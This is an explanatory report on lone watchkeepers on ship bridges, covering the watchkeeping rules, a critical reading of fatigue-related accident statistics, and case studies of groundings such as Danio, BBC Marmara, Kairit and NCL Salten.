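# Sole watchkeepers on ship bridges: fatigue, groundings and collisions

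## What is a bridge watch, and when may one person keep it alone?

A merchant ship on passage needs somebody in charge of its navigation at all hours, so the crew divide the day into watches. During each watch a qualified deck officer, the officer of the watch (OOW), takes charge on the bridge, the control room from which the crew steer the ship. Acting for the master (the captain), the OOW keeps the ship on its planned route and clear of land and other ships. On small ships the master keeps watches too.

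At night a lookout should be on the bridge with the officer, with no task except to watch and listen. On small cargo ships the lookout is often missing. The officer is then a sole, or lone, watchkeeper, and spends hours with an autopilot and several screens while very little happens. Sometimes the officer falls asleep, or stays awake but stops watching, and the ship runs aground or hits another ship.

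Most of what we know in detail about these nights comes from accident investigators, above all the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), who reconstruct what happened and publish the causes. UK regulations give MAIB a single objective, to prevent future accidents, and bar it from apportioning blame except where that objective requires it. Its reports are inadmissible in court proceedings to determine liability, so witnesses have less reason to hold back. A separate body, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), handles prosecutions.

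### A night watch on a small cargo ship

MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio off Longstone* (2014) describes one such night in detail. Danio was an 80-metre general cargo ship with six people aboard: the master, a chief officer, a chief engineer, a cook and two able seamen. MAIB considered the heavy workload of the ship's two deck officers typical of many ships in the European coastal trades.

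On the evening of 15 March 2013, Danio left Perth, Scotland, for Genk, Belgium, with 1,500 tonnes of timber. The master had the first watch and was alone on the bridge after the harbour pilot left at 2000. He set the autopilot to a course of 143°, roughly south-east. In MAIB's account, he next adjusted the heading almost three hours later, at about 2255, changing it by a few degrees because the ship had drifted east of its intended line. At 2300, midnight by the ship's clocks, the chief officer took over.

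The new watch was no busier than the old one. The chief officer said he did paperwork, copied the points of the route from the electronic chart to the paper one, and wrote up the log. In the first hour or so, he needed to make only one small steering correction. By 0007 the master's adjustment had brought the ship back to its planned line, and the chief officer then had to turn the autopilot a few degrees to follow it. He did not, probably because he was already asleep, and at 0330 the ship ran onto the Farne Islands at 8 knots (about 15 km/h).

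The equipment on such a bridge does a good deal of the work, within limits that matter later. An autopilot compares the compass heading with the heading that the officer has chosen and moves the rudder to close the gap. In this basic form it takes no account of position, so wind and tide can push a ship sideways towards the shore while the heading stays perfect. Danio's drift to the east was a mild case. (Some ships have a more elaborate version, track control, which steers along a planned line.)

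Radar sends out radio pulses and uses the echoes to show the distance and direction of ships and land. It can calculate from successive echoes how close another ship will pass, and sound an alarm if that distance falls below a limit the officer has set. An Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. It receives the same information from nearby vessels that have transponders, but does not detect those without one.

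An electronic chart shows the ship's satellite position on a map of the sea. An approved system, known as ECDIS, may replace paper charts and can warn of shallow water or a departure from the route. Danio had a simpler, unapproved system, and its officers relied on it even though paper charts were supposed to be the primary means of navigation. Nobody had switched on the bridge's watch alarm, a timer that calls for help unless somebody keeps resetting it.

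The officer's remaining work is mainly checking and looking. The international watchkeeping code requires checks of heading, position and speed "at sufficiently frequent intervals", and regular checks that the lights, radio and other equipment work. It also lists when the officer must call the master, such as when visibility is failing, traffic is worrying or a landmark does not appear on time. Only two of the officer's routine checks have a fixed frequency. The officer must measure the compass error and test the autopilot manually, each at least once a watch.

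In clear weather on open water, an officer can spend an hour glancing at the instruments and out of the window without touching anything. Even these checks had become less frequent on Danio, where the inspectors who detained the ship after the grounding found two-hour gaps between the positions on its paper charts. The workload can also rise with little warning. The code warns that under automatic steering it is "highly dangerous" to let a situation develop to the point where an officer without assistance has to stop keeping a lookout to take emergency action.

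### Two watch patterns

The number of watchkeepers on board determines their watch schedule. With three, each can keep four hours of watch followed by eight hours off, twice a day (four-on/eight-off, or 4/8). With two, they usually alternate every six hours (six-on/six-off, or 6/6). MCA's *Fatigue research project 8hrs on 8hrs off seafarers watch keeping system* describes both schedules as typical. Larger ships tend to have enough officers for 4/8, but a small coaster often has only a master and a chief officer, who must split each day's watches between them.

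A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, determines how many officers it must carry and issues a certificate stating the minimum crew. Danio's certificate, from Antigua and Barbuda, required six people, or five if the master or chief officer also held an engineer's licence. It did not require a third deck officer, so the ship ran watches of six hours on and six hours off (6/6).

An officer keeps watch for 56 hours a week at sea under 4/8 (four hours on, eight off) and 84 hours under 6/6 (six on, six off). The international minimum of 77 hours of rest in any seven days leaves at most 91 hours for all work. That allows up to 35 hours a week for paperwork, maintenance and drills under 4/8, but only seven under 6/6. An officer on 6/6 must also get all sleep in gaps of less than six hours. Port calls change these figures because sea watches stop and cargo work begins. On Danio,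 the chief officer was responsible for the cargo work.

### The lookout rules

Rule 5 of the COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, requires vessels of every size to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" continuously, day and night. They must also use all other available means that suit the circumstances, to allow a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. MCA's *MGN 369 (M+F) Amendment 1*, a guidance note on restricted visibility, counts radar, AIS and distress radio equipment among those means. This equipment supplements sight and hearing but does not replace them. Rule 5 does not specify how many people a proper lookout takes.

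The rules on lookouts are in STCW, the convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping, which states agreed at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping. Its mandatory chapter on watches, IMO's *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, took its present form in 2010. The chapter treats keeping a lookout as a job in itself. The lookout must be able to give it full attention, and nobody may assign the lookout other duties that could interfere. A person steering by hand does not count as the lookout, except on small ships with a clear all-round view from the wheel and nothing to impair night vision.

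On that footing an officer who also navigates, plots positions and answers the radio could never double as the lookout. The code makes one exception. The officer may be the sole lookout in daylight, provided that on each such occasion:

- a careful assessment has established "without doubt" that it is safe;
- the assessment has taken full account of all relevant factors, including the weather, the visibility, the density of traffic, nearby dangers to navigation, and the attention that the officer needs in or near a traffic separation scheme (a system of one-way lanes for ships);
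- help is immediately available to come to the bridge when any change in the situation requires it.

The code has no matching exception for darkness, though it does not explicitly forbid a lone night watch. Under its one paragraph on the hours of darkness, the master and the officer must have due regard to the bridge equipment, its limitations and the safeguards in place when they arrange lookout duty. The rest of the text weighs against reading this as permission to replace a person with good equipment, because the general rule requires a lookout free of conflicting duties, the only exception is for daylight, and an instruction on how to arrange lookout duty presupposes that somebody is doing it. MAIB also concludes that the code does not allow a lone watch in darkness. An early resolution of the IMO Assembly had already limited the practice to daylight and required an assessment on each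 occasion.

Some states have more explicit rules of their own. A 2012 directive from Antigua and Barbuda, which applied to the ship Danio, requires a lookout on the bridge throughout the hours of darkness to assist the officer.

British guidance is less uniform in its wording. In a May 2000 note, *Look-out During Periods of Darkness and Restricted Visibility* (MGN 137), the MCA "strongly advised" ships not to operate with the officer as sole lookout in the dark. It added that masters "ought not" to do so and that, depending on the circumstances, those who did ran a serious risk of prosecution. MCA (2025), a safety spotlight published in July 2025 after several fatal and serious accidents, cites the same note as requiring that in darkness and restricted visibility "a separate and dedicated lookout must be maintained at all times". It also tells crews to use the alarms on radar, ECDIS and the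 bridge to support a proper lookout, not to replace it.

The firmer verb is a paraphrase of the old note and did not change the law. Legal force comes from UK regulations of 1996 and 1997, which apply the COLREGs and the STCW watchkeeping standards to UK ships anywhere and to other ships in UK waters. The authorities have enforced these regulations. UK P&I Club's *Maintaining a proper lookout during the hours of darkness* (2008), a bulletin from an insurer of shipowners, reports a case in which a master ordered a mate to keep the bridge alone at night so that the seamen would be free for day work. Both the master and the management company were fined.

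The STCW text is under review, but its lookout rules have not changed so far. The training amendments that took effect this year concern violence and harassment, according to IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026*. The wider review began with a list of more than 400 gaps, published in IMO's *Template and additional information for the submission of proposals for phase 2* (2025). One entry quotes the sole-lookout paragraph, which still applies only in daylight, and suggests also requiring a working watch alarm. Others point out that the code does not define "look-out", that daylight hours vary with place and season, and that the detailed watchkeeping provisions may leave too little room for automation.

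Those last two proposals could change the rule in opposite directions. IMO's *Comprehensive review of the STCW Convention and Code* puts approval of a revised treaty in 2029 or 2030, while the Nautical Institute's *IMO STCW Review* predicts that nothing will be final before the summer of 2030.

### Lawfully alone, and alone in breach

An officer may thus be alone on the bridge by day under certain conditions, but not after dark. On Danio, the officer on watch decided whether to use a lookout by day, which the code allows if somebody makes the assessment each time and help is close at hand. A notice on the bridge named one of the able seamen and the cook as lookouts for the night watches, but the cook was not qualified as a lookout, and in practice the ship never used one. The master's hours alone after dark were therefore as much a breach as the chief officer's, although nothing went wrong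 during them.

The same holds for any ship under STCW whose officer is the only lookout at night. Accidents on such watches are good evidence of what happens when ships sail without the required lookout, but much weaker evidence of whether the rules are strict enough, because the ships were not following them. Accidents on daylight watches are better evidence on that question, but their facts need careful reading because permission to keep watch alone can lapse during a watch. If fog comes down or traffic thickens, the earlier assessment no longer holds and the officer has to call somebody to the bridge.

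## How many accidents involve a lone watchkeeper, and what do the counts show?

General accident statistics rarely record how many people were on the bridge, so counts of lone-watch accidents come from reading investigation reports case by case. The main British count is in MAIB's *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004). The chief inspector commissioned it in 2003 after a series of accidents that MAIB called "remarkably similar" in its *Report on the investigation into the grounding of Lerrix* (2006).

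### The 2004 study

The study covered merchant ships of more than 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume (Danio measured 1,499). The ships were under way without a pilot, and MAIB had examined their accidents between 1994 and 2003, either in full or in a shorter preliminary examination. MAIB repeated the main results in its Danio report:

- a third of all the groundings involved a fatigued officer alone on the bridge at night;
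- a third of all the accidents at night involved a sole watchkeeper;
- two-thirds of the vessels in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout.

The last figure concerns the quality of the lookout, which can be poor even with two people on watch. Standard Club's *Standard Safety* (2009), an insurer's bulletin, adds that in 60% of the collisions the watchkeeper knew the other ship was there. In those cases, a second person might have prompted the watchkeeper to act sooner, but would not have been the first to notice the other ship.

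The groundings follow a more regular pattern. Of 23 ships that ran aground, 11 did so between midnight and 0600, and MAIB considered fatigue a contributory factor in nine of those 11. In eight of the nine, the ship carried only two watchkeeping officers and had no lookout posted, the autopilot was steering, the watch alarm was missing or not in use, and the lone officer had fallen asleep. The Danio grounding, nine years after the study came out, matched all of these details.

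These counts are small, which percentages tend to hide. Eight ships out of 23 is 35%, so the headline figure of a third of groundings may be based on little more than those eight. The 23 were not a random sample of groundings, but even if they had been, eight cases would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 19% and 55%. *Fatigue in the shipping industry*, a literature review, cites the study as finding fatigue in 82% of the groundings between midnight and 0600, which is nine cases out of 11.

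The time of day is probably the study's most reliable result. If groundings were spread evenly around the clock, about six of the 23 would fall in the six hours after midnight. Eleven did, so groundings were 2.75 times as frequent per hour in that period as in the rest of the day. Coasters often handle cargo by day and sail in the evening, so part of the excess may reflect more ships at sea at night. If twice as many ships were at sea in those hours as in the rest of the day, the ratio per ship would be about 1.4.

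### Later British counts

MAIB later applied the same selection criteria to the years after the study. By June 2013 it had investigated 12 more groundings, not including Danio, in which it considered fatigue the main reason the watchkeeper fell asleep. In nine of the 12, the sleeping officer was on a 6/6 schedule.

The count alone is weak evidence that the 6/6 pattern leads directly to cumulative fatigue, though MAIB took these cases as further confirmation of it. Ships with two deck officers usually run 6/6. If three-quarters of the ships in question did, we would expect nine of the 12 cases to involve 6/6 even if the schedule were harmless. Studies that measure sleep under different schedules are much better evidence.

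The next count uses a broader definition. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards*, a two-page safety flyer published in November 2023, covers the period from June 2009, when IMO first made watch alarms mandatory. In that period MAIB completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts (a ship striking a fixed object such as a quay). Twenty involved a sole watchkeeper at night or in restricted visibility "and/or" a disabled watch alarm.

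The earlier figure of a third was a share of night accidents, while the 81 investigations include accidents by day, so 20 out of 81, about a quarter, is not evidence of an improvement. The 20 may also include ships that had a lookout on the bridge and a disabled alarm, so it is an upper limit on the number of lone watches in darkness or poor visibility. Some of the 12 groundings are probably among the 20, so the two counts can't be added together.

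MAIB's inspectors have at times suggested a much higher proportion, based on experience. The study found a sole watchkeeper in a third of night accidents, but two years later MAIB's *Safety Digest* (2006) stated that the officer had stood the lookout down in "nearly all recent cases" of collision and grounding at night or in restricted visibility. The digest gives no numbers, and "recent cases" could mean a handful, so the study's fraction is the better guide for its period, though it may be too low for the years that followed.

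The figures for 2024 and 2025 are mostly overall totals, and none of those cited here separates lone watches from accompanied ones. IIMS's *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published* quotes the chief inspector's view that significant collisions and groundings of merchant vessels "show no sign of reducing". Marina Civil's *UK MAIB annual data 2025* lists 67 collisions and 64 contacts for 2025. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) received 4,174 incident reports in 2025 and lists failure to keep an effective lookout as a common problem on domestic commercial vessels.

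The British counts of merchant ships also leave out fishing vessels. After Crystal Stream ran aground in Loch Fyne, Scotland, in June 2025 and was lost, MAIB issued the fishing industry a flyer on lone watchkeeping and fatigue, *Is your watch alarm operational?*

### Counts that start from sleep or fatigue

Other researchers started with accidents in which somebody was asleep or tired and looked for what else they had in common. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) did this for cargo ships and tankers in issue 40 of its digest. Almost all the ships had crews of three to six and a single person on bridge watch, and almost all were on autopilot. In 70% of the accidents, the watchkeeper was sitting in a chair. About 80% of the accidents were groundings, and 90% happened between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m.

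The Japanese accidents resemble the British ones even though the two sets of ships hardly overlap. About 60% of the Japanese accidents involved ships of 200 to 500 tons, below the minimum size in MAIB's study, and 60% happened around the Seto Inland Sea, a busy stretch of sheltered water with many narrow channels. But the Japanese accidents were much more concentrated at night than the British groundings. Dozing accidents were 18 times as frequent per hour between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. as in the other 16 hours, a difference too large for sailing schedules to explain.

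JTSB also found that 40% of the accidents happened in March and April, a sixth of the year. It linked this to warmer weather and warned that some hay fever medicines cause drowsiness. Ships presumably do not carry fewer watchkeepers in spring, so something other than manning must explain the peak.

Nearly all these officers were alone, but that does not by itself show that being alone contributed to the accidents. A small Japanese coaster with a crew of four may have one person on the bridge on every watch, in which case almost any accident aboard would involve a lone watchkeeper. Alternatively, officers may doze just as often with a lookout beside them, but the lookout wakes them before an accident happens. The second explanation would be a good argument for having a lookout, but a list of accidents cannot show which explanation is right.

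In *Common patterns in aggregated accident analysis charts from human fatigue-related groundings*, Akhtar and Utne identified 33 fatigue-related accidents between 1999 and 2011 from British and Norwegian investigation reports. Of these, 17 were groundings and 16 were collisions. They charted each accident with CREAM, a method first developed for the nuclear industry. The analyst picks the immediate error, such as a missed observation, from a fixed list, then chooses from the factors listed as possibly behind it, and repeats the process until there are no more options. Akhtar and Utne then combined the charts to see which factors recurred together.

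Irregular working hours appeared in 27 of the 33 accidents, and in 22 the officer had no lookout. The officer had fallen asleep in about 40% of the accidents, or roughly 13, including about 11 of the 17 groundings but only two of the 16 collisions. All but one of the groundings happened between 2200 and 0700, mostly after 0200 and in calm seas with good visibility. The collisions mostly happened by day or in the evening, typically after the ships had seen each other and somebody then misjudged the situation or acted too late. Communication failures appeared in 11 of the collisions but in only four of the groundings.

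Akhtar and Utne chose the accidents for fatigue, so its presence in nearly every chart doesn't show how common it is. Their criteria were also broad. An accident qualified if the investigators explicitly suspected fatigue, or if two or more factors from a list that included shift work, monotony and the hour of the day seemed to be present. Many ordinary night watches would meet the second condition. The contrast between groundings and collisions is more informative, because both groups were selected by the same criteria. It suggests that lone officers who fall asleep mainly cause groundings.

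Alcohol complicates even that, because about a fifth of the officers were under its influence, including those in roughly six of the 17 groundings. CREAM's list has no entry for alcohol or for being asleep, so an officer who had been drinking and one worn out by port calls could both appear in the charts under "fatigue".

The 33 accidents include the grounding of Lerrix, the ship in MAIB's 2006 report, and several other groundings that MAIB investigated in the years its inspectors' own counts cover. Akhtar and Utne's agreement with MAIB therefore rests partly on the same reports. The Japanese figures are a more independent check.

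### How an accident gets into a count

MAIB fully investigates only a small fraction of the accidents reported to it. In 2024 it raised 1,515 accident reports and began 15 investigations, about one for every hundred reports, according to All at Sea's *MAIB Publishes Annual Report 2024*. The 2004 study was less selective because it included preliminary examinations. Standard Club says the study drew on more than 1,600 reported accidents and near collisions, while Akhtar and Utne say its conclusions rest on 66 investigation reports.

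Inspectors pick cases for their severity and for the lessons they expect to draw. They are more likely to investigate a ship full of fuel that runs onto a nature reserve while its lone watchkeeper sleeps than a minor grounding with a full bridge team. This would raise the share of lone watchkeepers among investigated accidents above their share among all accidents, though the size of the effect is unknown.

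Counts from wider sets of accidents give much lower figures. Akhtar and Utne cite a 2007 study by Gould and Koefoed, in which watchkeepers falling asleep influenced at least eight of 88 groundings in Norwegian waters in 2006. That is at least 9%, compared with MAIB's figure of one third for fatigued lone officers at night. The US National Academies cite a Coast Guard study that found fatigue listed as a direct or indirect cause for about one in 200 vessels involved in accidents between 1981 and 1985.

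The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. According to the Coast Guard study, fatigue was probably substantially under-reported, because most accidents were not investigated in enough detail to identify it. The cases that investigators choose to examine closely probably overstate the problem, while databases of all accidents miss much of it. The true share of groundings with a sleeping officer could be well above Norway's 9% or well below MAIB's third.

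Even a full investigation often has to infer that a watchkeeper fell asleep, and why. Danio's chief officer admitted falling asleep on the bridge sofa after putting in eye drops, but MAIB could not establish when. It had to work from the ship's unchanged heading and from a lighthouse that an alert officer could have seen for almost three hours before the grounding. The chief officer had also plotted a 0300 position on the chart after the accident. If he had not admitted falling asleep, the same evidence might have fitted an officer who was awake but absorbed in paperwork.

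Classing an officer who fell asleep as fatigued takes further judgement. After the master of Lerrix fell asleep alone on watch in 2005, MAIB found the rest records inaccurate, so it estimated his hours from logbooks and put them into a computer model of fatigue. The model indicated that his work over the previous 40 days had not generally caused significantly elevated fatigue, as long as he kept to his normal pattern. MAIB attributed his tiredness largely to a disturbed final day, when he was worried about navigating the River Elbe and distressed by a colleague's death. The counts still include him as a fatigued officer on 6/6 watches.

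An officer who dozes for 20 minutes in open water and wakes in time usually doesn't appear in accident records. Accident counts are therefore a poor measure of how often officers sleep on watch, and anonymous surveys of officers are a better source.

### Is a lone watch more dangerous?

Even if there were no selection bias and a sole watchkeeper really was involved in a third of all night accidents, that would not show that keeping watch alone is dangerous. We would also need to know how much of the night ships sail with one person on the bridge.

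Call the share of night accidents with a lone watchkeeper *p*, and the share of night hours sailed alone *e* (for exposure). If a fleet has *A* accidents in *H* night hours at sea, lone watches have *pA* accidents in *eH* hours. Accompanied watches have (1 − *p*)*A* accidents in (1 − *e*)*H* hours. Dividing the first accident rate by the second cancels *A* and *H*:

relative risk = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*e* / (1 − *e*)]

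With *p* at one-third, the first bracket is 0.5. The values of *e* in this table are invented to show how much the result depends on them. The last column halves the result by adding a second invented assumption, that investigators are twice as likely to take up an accident if the officer was alone.

| Share of night hours sailed alone (invented) | Relative risk of a lone watch | Relative risk if investigators favour lone-watch accidents two to one (invented) |
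|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| One-third | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The same accident count can thus make a lone watch look more than four times as dangerous as an accompanied one, or half as dangerous. The two accident rates are equal when *e* equals *p*. Leaving selection aside, MAIB's figure implies a higher accident rate on lone watches only if ships of the kind it studied had a lone watchkeeper for less than a third of their night hours.

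None of the counts includes a measurement of *e*. The Lerrix report states that MAIB's statistics show a greater risk of grounding for general cargo ships under 3,000 tons with only two watchkeeping officers, but it gives no accident rates. Danio never used a lookout, so its *e* was 100%, and the master, mate and cook of Lerrix all told MAIB that officers commonly sent the lookout below at night. But these two ships came to notice because they ran aground, so they can't be treated as representative of the rest of the fleet.

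Ships' paperwork would be a poor guide to how many hours watchkeepers spend alone on the bridge. An estimate based on the watch plan on Danio's bridge, for example, would have put that ship's night hours with a lone watchkeeper at zero. A better estimate would need observers aboard a random sample of ships, bridge recordings, or anonymous surveys of crews.

Even a good estimate of *e* would not show how much a lookout improves safety, because officers do not send lookouts away at random. They may do it mostly on quiet nights in open water, where there is little to hit, which would make lone watches look safer than they are. Lone watches can also look more dangerous than they are, because ships that sail without lookouts often also have tired officers and alarms that do not sound. A fair comparison would have to match ships for traffic, distance from land, crew size and hours of work.

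Individual investigations, unlike accident counts, examine what a second person could have done in a particular accident. On Lerrix, MAIB concluded that a lookout who stayed on the bridge could have woken the master at once or called the mate, and that the grounding "could easily have been avoided". That conclusion doesn't depend on exposure data, but it assumes that the lookout would have stayed awake and noticed that the master was asleep.

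## What happens when the only person on the bridge falls asleep?

When a lone officer falls asleep, the autopilot holds the ship's heading, so at first nothing happens. The trouble starts when the officer misses the next action, usually a turn. The ship then continues straight off its route until somebody wakes up or it hits something.

### Danio's last port call

The chief officer of Danio was short of sleep before his watch began. In MAIB's reconstruction, he was on watch until the ship arrived in Perth at 1800 on 14 March 2013, and then supervised loading until 2300, which made 17 hours of work in 24. He slept for about five hours before loading resumed at 0600. The ship sailed at 1725 on 15 March. He went to his cabin at around 1800 and slept for nearly four hours.

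In the 29 hours between arriving in Perth and taking over the watch at 2300, he had about nine hours of sleep, split into two periods. The week was not unusual, as Danio had made ten port calls in six weeks, so a day in port disrupted his routine every four days on average.

By 2307 the autopilot was steering the master's adjusted heading of 147°, which it held for the rest of the night. The chief officer was awake for at least part of the watch, when he added a leg to the route on the electronic chart. The new leg would have taken the ship closer to the coast after it passed the Farne Islands. He did not change the paper chart or tell the master.

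At some point he sat on the bridge sofa to put in his eye drops, rested his head on its back to keep them in, and fell asleep.

The watchkeeper missed a small course correction due at 0007, and MAIB thought he had probably fallen asleep within the first hour of his watch. He saw the Farne Islands lighthouse only after the ship had grounded.

His account suggests a later time, since he said he had updated the logbook at 0100. But the 0100 position marked on the paper chart was almost a mile east of where the ship had been. MAIB was almost certain that he marked it after the accident, as he admitted doing with the 0300 position, so there is little reason to rely on the 0100 log entry.

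### How far the ship ran, and why it hit the islands

If Danio maintained its speed of 8 knots all night, it covered about 27 nautical miles (50 km) with nobody in control between the missed correction and the grounding at 0330. If the chief officer really was awake until 0100, the distance was still 20 nautical miles (37 km).

The error that put the ship ashore was only four degrees, the difference between the heading of 147° and the planned 143°. Over 27 miles, ignoring the tide, that moves a ship sideways by

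27 × sin 4° ≈ 1.9 nautical miles.

The planned route passed two miles east of Longstone, the island Danio hit, so an error too small to notice from the bridge window used up almost the whole margin. The official sailing directions advised ships to stay further out at night, in depths found about three miles east of the island. (The UK Hydrographic Office has since removed the depth from that advice.) With the same error, a route three miles off would have taken Danio past the rocks with about a mile to spare, even with its officer asleep.

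The impact woke the master, the chief engineer and the chief officer, who put both engines half astern. The master stopped the engines, had the tanks checked, and at about 0400 called the owner, who told him to fill the ballast tanks to hold the ship in place. The master did not tell the coastguard until 0431, an hour after the grounding.

A lifeboat failed to tow Danio off the rocks. Then gales set in, and the ship stayed aground in a nature reserve for 12 days. Nobody was hurt, and the fuel tanks did not leak. The repairs needed about 40 tonnes of new steel, and the ship was in dry dock until the end of August.

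### The safeguards missing on Danio

The ship's own risk assessment for groundings, updated in December 2012, listed a lookout, the master's night orders, frequent position checks and a "dead man alarm". According to MAIB, the crew ignored all of these measures in practice:

- Lookout: two able seamen held the certificate for the job, although the master did not know this about one of them. Neither was on the bridge.
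- Watch alarm: the owners had installed a new one eight months earlier, and it worked. In automatic mode it would have started whenever somebody engaged the autopilot. The master and chief officer, both on their first contract with the company, did not know the unit well and kept it off.
- Night orders: the order book had no entry after January 2011, so the chief officer had no written instructions on how to track the ship's progress.
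- Position checks: nothing on the paper chart showed that anybody had checked the satellite position by radar or by sight. Somebody probably added the only two positions on it after the accident.
- Rest records: accurate ones could have shown that the officers needed time in port to sleep, but the crew altered them to fit the legal limits.

MAIB concluded that the alarm would probably have woken the chief officer and, failing that, would have woken the master in his cabin. It said only that a lookout "might" have prevented the accident. Even if the alarm had been at its longest permitted setting, 12 minutes without a reset, Danio would have gone only about 1.6 nautical miles (3 km) before the first warning.

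### BBC Marmara: a full set of officers

A third watchkeeper might not have solved the problem on Danio, whose two watchkeepers were both overworked. BBC Marmara, a 116-metre cargo ship, had three, working four hours on and eight off, and carried 12 people when its certificate required eight. It still ran aground in the Little Minch, off the west coast of Scotland, on 25 July 2021, with the only watchkeeper on duty asleep.

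According to MAIB's report on *the grounding of the general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023), an able seaman learned of a death in his family the evening before the grounding and invited three of the crew to his cabin. From about 2030 they drank beer and Jägermeister (35% alcohol). One of the three was the second officer, who left at about 2330 to take the midnight watch. Another was the ordinary seaman who, on paper, was the lookout for that watch.

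At 0017 the able seaman and a cadet came up to the bridge with three more cans of beer, which the master had given them. They talked and played music, and the second officer showed the cadet how to make a routine radio report to the coastguard. By 0058 the second officer was alone on the bridge.

At 0210 the ship missed a planned turn. Four minutes later the electronic chart system began sounding an alarm because the ship was more than 1,000 metres off its route. The alarm sounded 15 times before the second officer changed course. His new heading of 070° took the ship back towards its planned track of 062°, so he needed to turn again when the ship reached it.

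The officer had steered back towards the planned route but never straightened up on reaching it. From 0248 the bridge recorder picked up loud, intermittent snoring. The ship crossed the route, carried on towards the island of Eilean Trodday and hit it at 0332 at 11.2 knots, having covered about 8 nautical miles (15 km) in those 44 minutes. Danio had run aground in much the same way, with nobody awake to straighten up after an officer had steered back towards the route.

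The chart system might have woken him a second time. A planning service had approved a route with an alarm limit of 710 metres on that side, but the crew had loaded a different version, probably by mistake. Its limit of 1,000 metres reached across the island, so the ship could run ashore without setting off that alarm.

A separate look-ahead alarm did sound at 0330, but the crew had set it to give two minutes' warning, which was less than 700 metres at that speed. MAIB pointed out that these alarms are designed to alert a conscious officer, but it thought the earlier alarm had woken the second officer after the missed turn.

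Coastguard officers at Stornoway could also see the ship on their screens. After another cargo ship ran aground nearby in 2020, they had added an alert for vessels that left the recommended route. BBC Marmara triggered it at 0237. The officer on duty acknowledged the alert but did not call the ship, because it was then heading back towards the route.

At 0243 the ship passed a reporting point without making its radio report. The coastguard officer did not follow this up either, because the station was helping colleagues in Aberdeen with a rescue. The coastguard called the ship at 0332, after receiving an alert that it had slowed down.

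MAIB judged that the alcohol would have made the second officer more likely to fall asleep at an hour when people are already prone to sleep. It is therefore unclear whether a sober officer on the same schedule would have stayed awake. The case does show that a ship with three watchkeepers can still depend entirely on one of them if nobody else is on the bridge and the watch alarm is off.

### When calls from shore fail

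A call from Stornoway might not have woken the second officer anyway. Late one evening in March 2022, the master of Emma Janneke, a cargo ship under the same management as BBC Marmara, fell asleep on watch in the Dover Strait. The coastguard at Dover saw the ship leave its traffic lane and tried several times to reach it by voice radio and by digital calls that sound an alarm on the bridge, but the master did not wake.

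According to MAIB's preliminary assessment, the ship crossed a sandbank and passed within about 550 metres of a lightship. The master had been asleep for at least an hour and a half when the third officer came up to take over the watch.

Something very similar happened to Kairit, a coaster carrying wheat from Mukran, Germany, to Immingham, England, in October 2024. Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit (MSIU) investigated because the ship flew the Maltese flag. Kairit's two watchkeepers alternated in shifts of seven and five hours rather than six. The chief officer kept watch from midnight to 0700 and from noon to 1700, and the master covered the rest.

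MSIU's *MV Kairit* (2025) estimates that the chief officer had been awake from about 0700 until the ship sailed at 2200. He then had about two hours to rest before a seven-hour watch. MSIU thought it improbable that he slept well for the full two hours, and doubted that this would have been enough even if he had.

Unlike Danio, Kairit had a lookout on the bridge for most of the night. The chief officer recalled that he began to feel tired after 0500 and sat down in a bridge chair. At about 0540 he sent the lookout to check the ship and measure the water in the cargo hold's drainage wells, a routine job on loaded voyages. Soon after, the chief officer fell asleep.

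By his own account, the watchkeeper felt tired for more than half an hour without falling asleep while the lookout was with him, then fell asleep within minutes of being left alone. If that is right, the lookout had been helping to keep him awake as well as watching the sea. However, a single case proves little, and MSIU had to assume how quickly he fell asleep.

Kairit was then in a traffic separation scheme off the southern tip of Sweden, heading 291° at about 8 knots and due to turn to 336°. The Swedish traffic service had already called once that morning, when the ship failed to change course on entering the scheme. The officer answered that call and made the turn, but he sounded tired.

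This time nobody answered. The Swedish service alerted its Danish counterpart at 0615, and from 0618 the Danes tried voice radio, digital radio alerts and a phone call to the shipping company, which also rang the ship. At about 0650 the master arrived to take over the watch. He found the phone ringing, the radio alarms sounding and the chief officer asleep in the chair. Kairit was a mile and a half off course and heading for the cliffs of Stevns Klint, in Denmark.

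The master turned the ship away in time. He had come up because the watch was due to change at 0700, and nothing in MSIU's account suggests that any of the radio calls had reached him before that. They were sounding on the bridge, where the only person who could answer was asleep. Unlike a radio call, a watch alarm goes on to sound in the cabins if nobody on the bridge responds. Kairit's alarm was switched off, and neither officer could remember whether it had been on at the start of the voyage.

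MSIU thought it highly probable that the chief officer was in deep sleep because half an hour of ringing did not wake him, though nobody was measuring his sleep. An officer can also respond to a call and still not take control. On Priscilla, a cargo ship that ran aground in the Pentland Firth in 2018, the officer had been distracted and possibly asleep for about two hours. He replied to two spoken warnings from shore but did too little to avoid the rocks.

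### NCL Salten and the missing key

The 135-metre container ship NCL Salten ran ashore at Byneset, near Trondheim, Norway, at 0506 on 22 May 2025. It was travelling at about 16 knots (30 km/h) and stopped seven metres from a house (Schuler, 2025, *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*). None of the 16 crew were hurt. The impact set off a clay slide, and according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, the people in the house had to move out for several months because the ground was unstable.

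Most of what we know about this accident comes from a port inspection, a criminal case and the press. These sources give less detail about matters such as the officers' sleep than a safety investigation would, and the people involved had legal reasons to be careful about what they said.

The second officer, who was alone on the bridge, admitted falling asleep. A Norwegian news agency quoted by CBS News (2025) reported that he missed a change of course at the entrance to the Trondheim fjord. He said no alarm had sounded, and the inspection confirmed that the watch alarm was off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025).

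The watchkeeper on NCL Salten could not have switched the alarm on. The captain had left it off when the ship sailed, and took the key with him when he handed over the watch at midnight, as Levold (2026) describes in *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*. The key is meant to stop other people from disabling the alarm.

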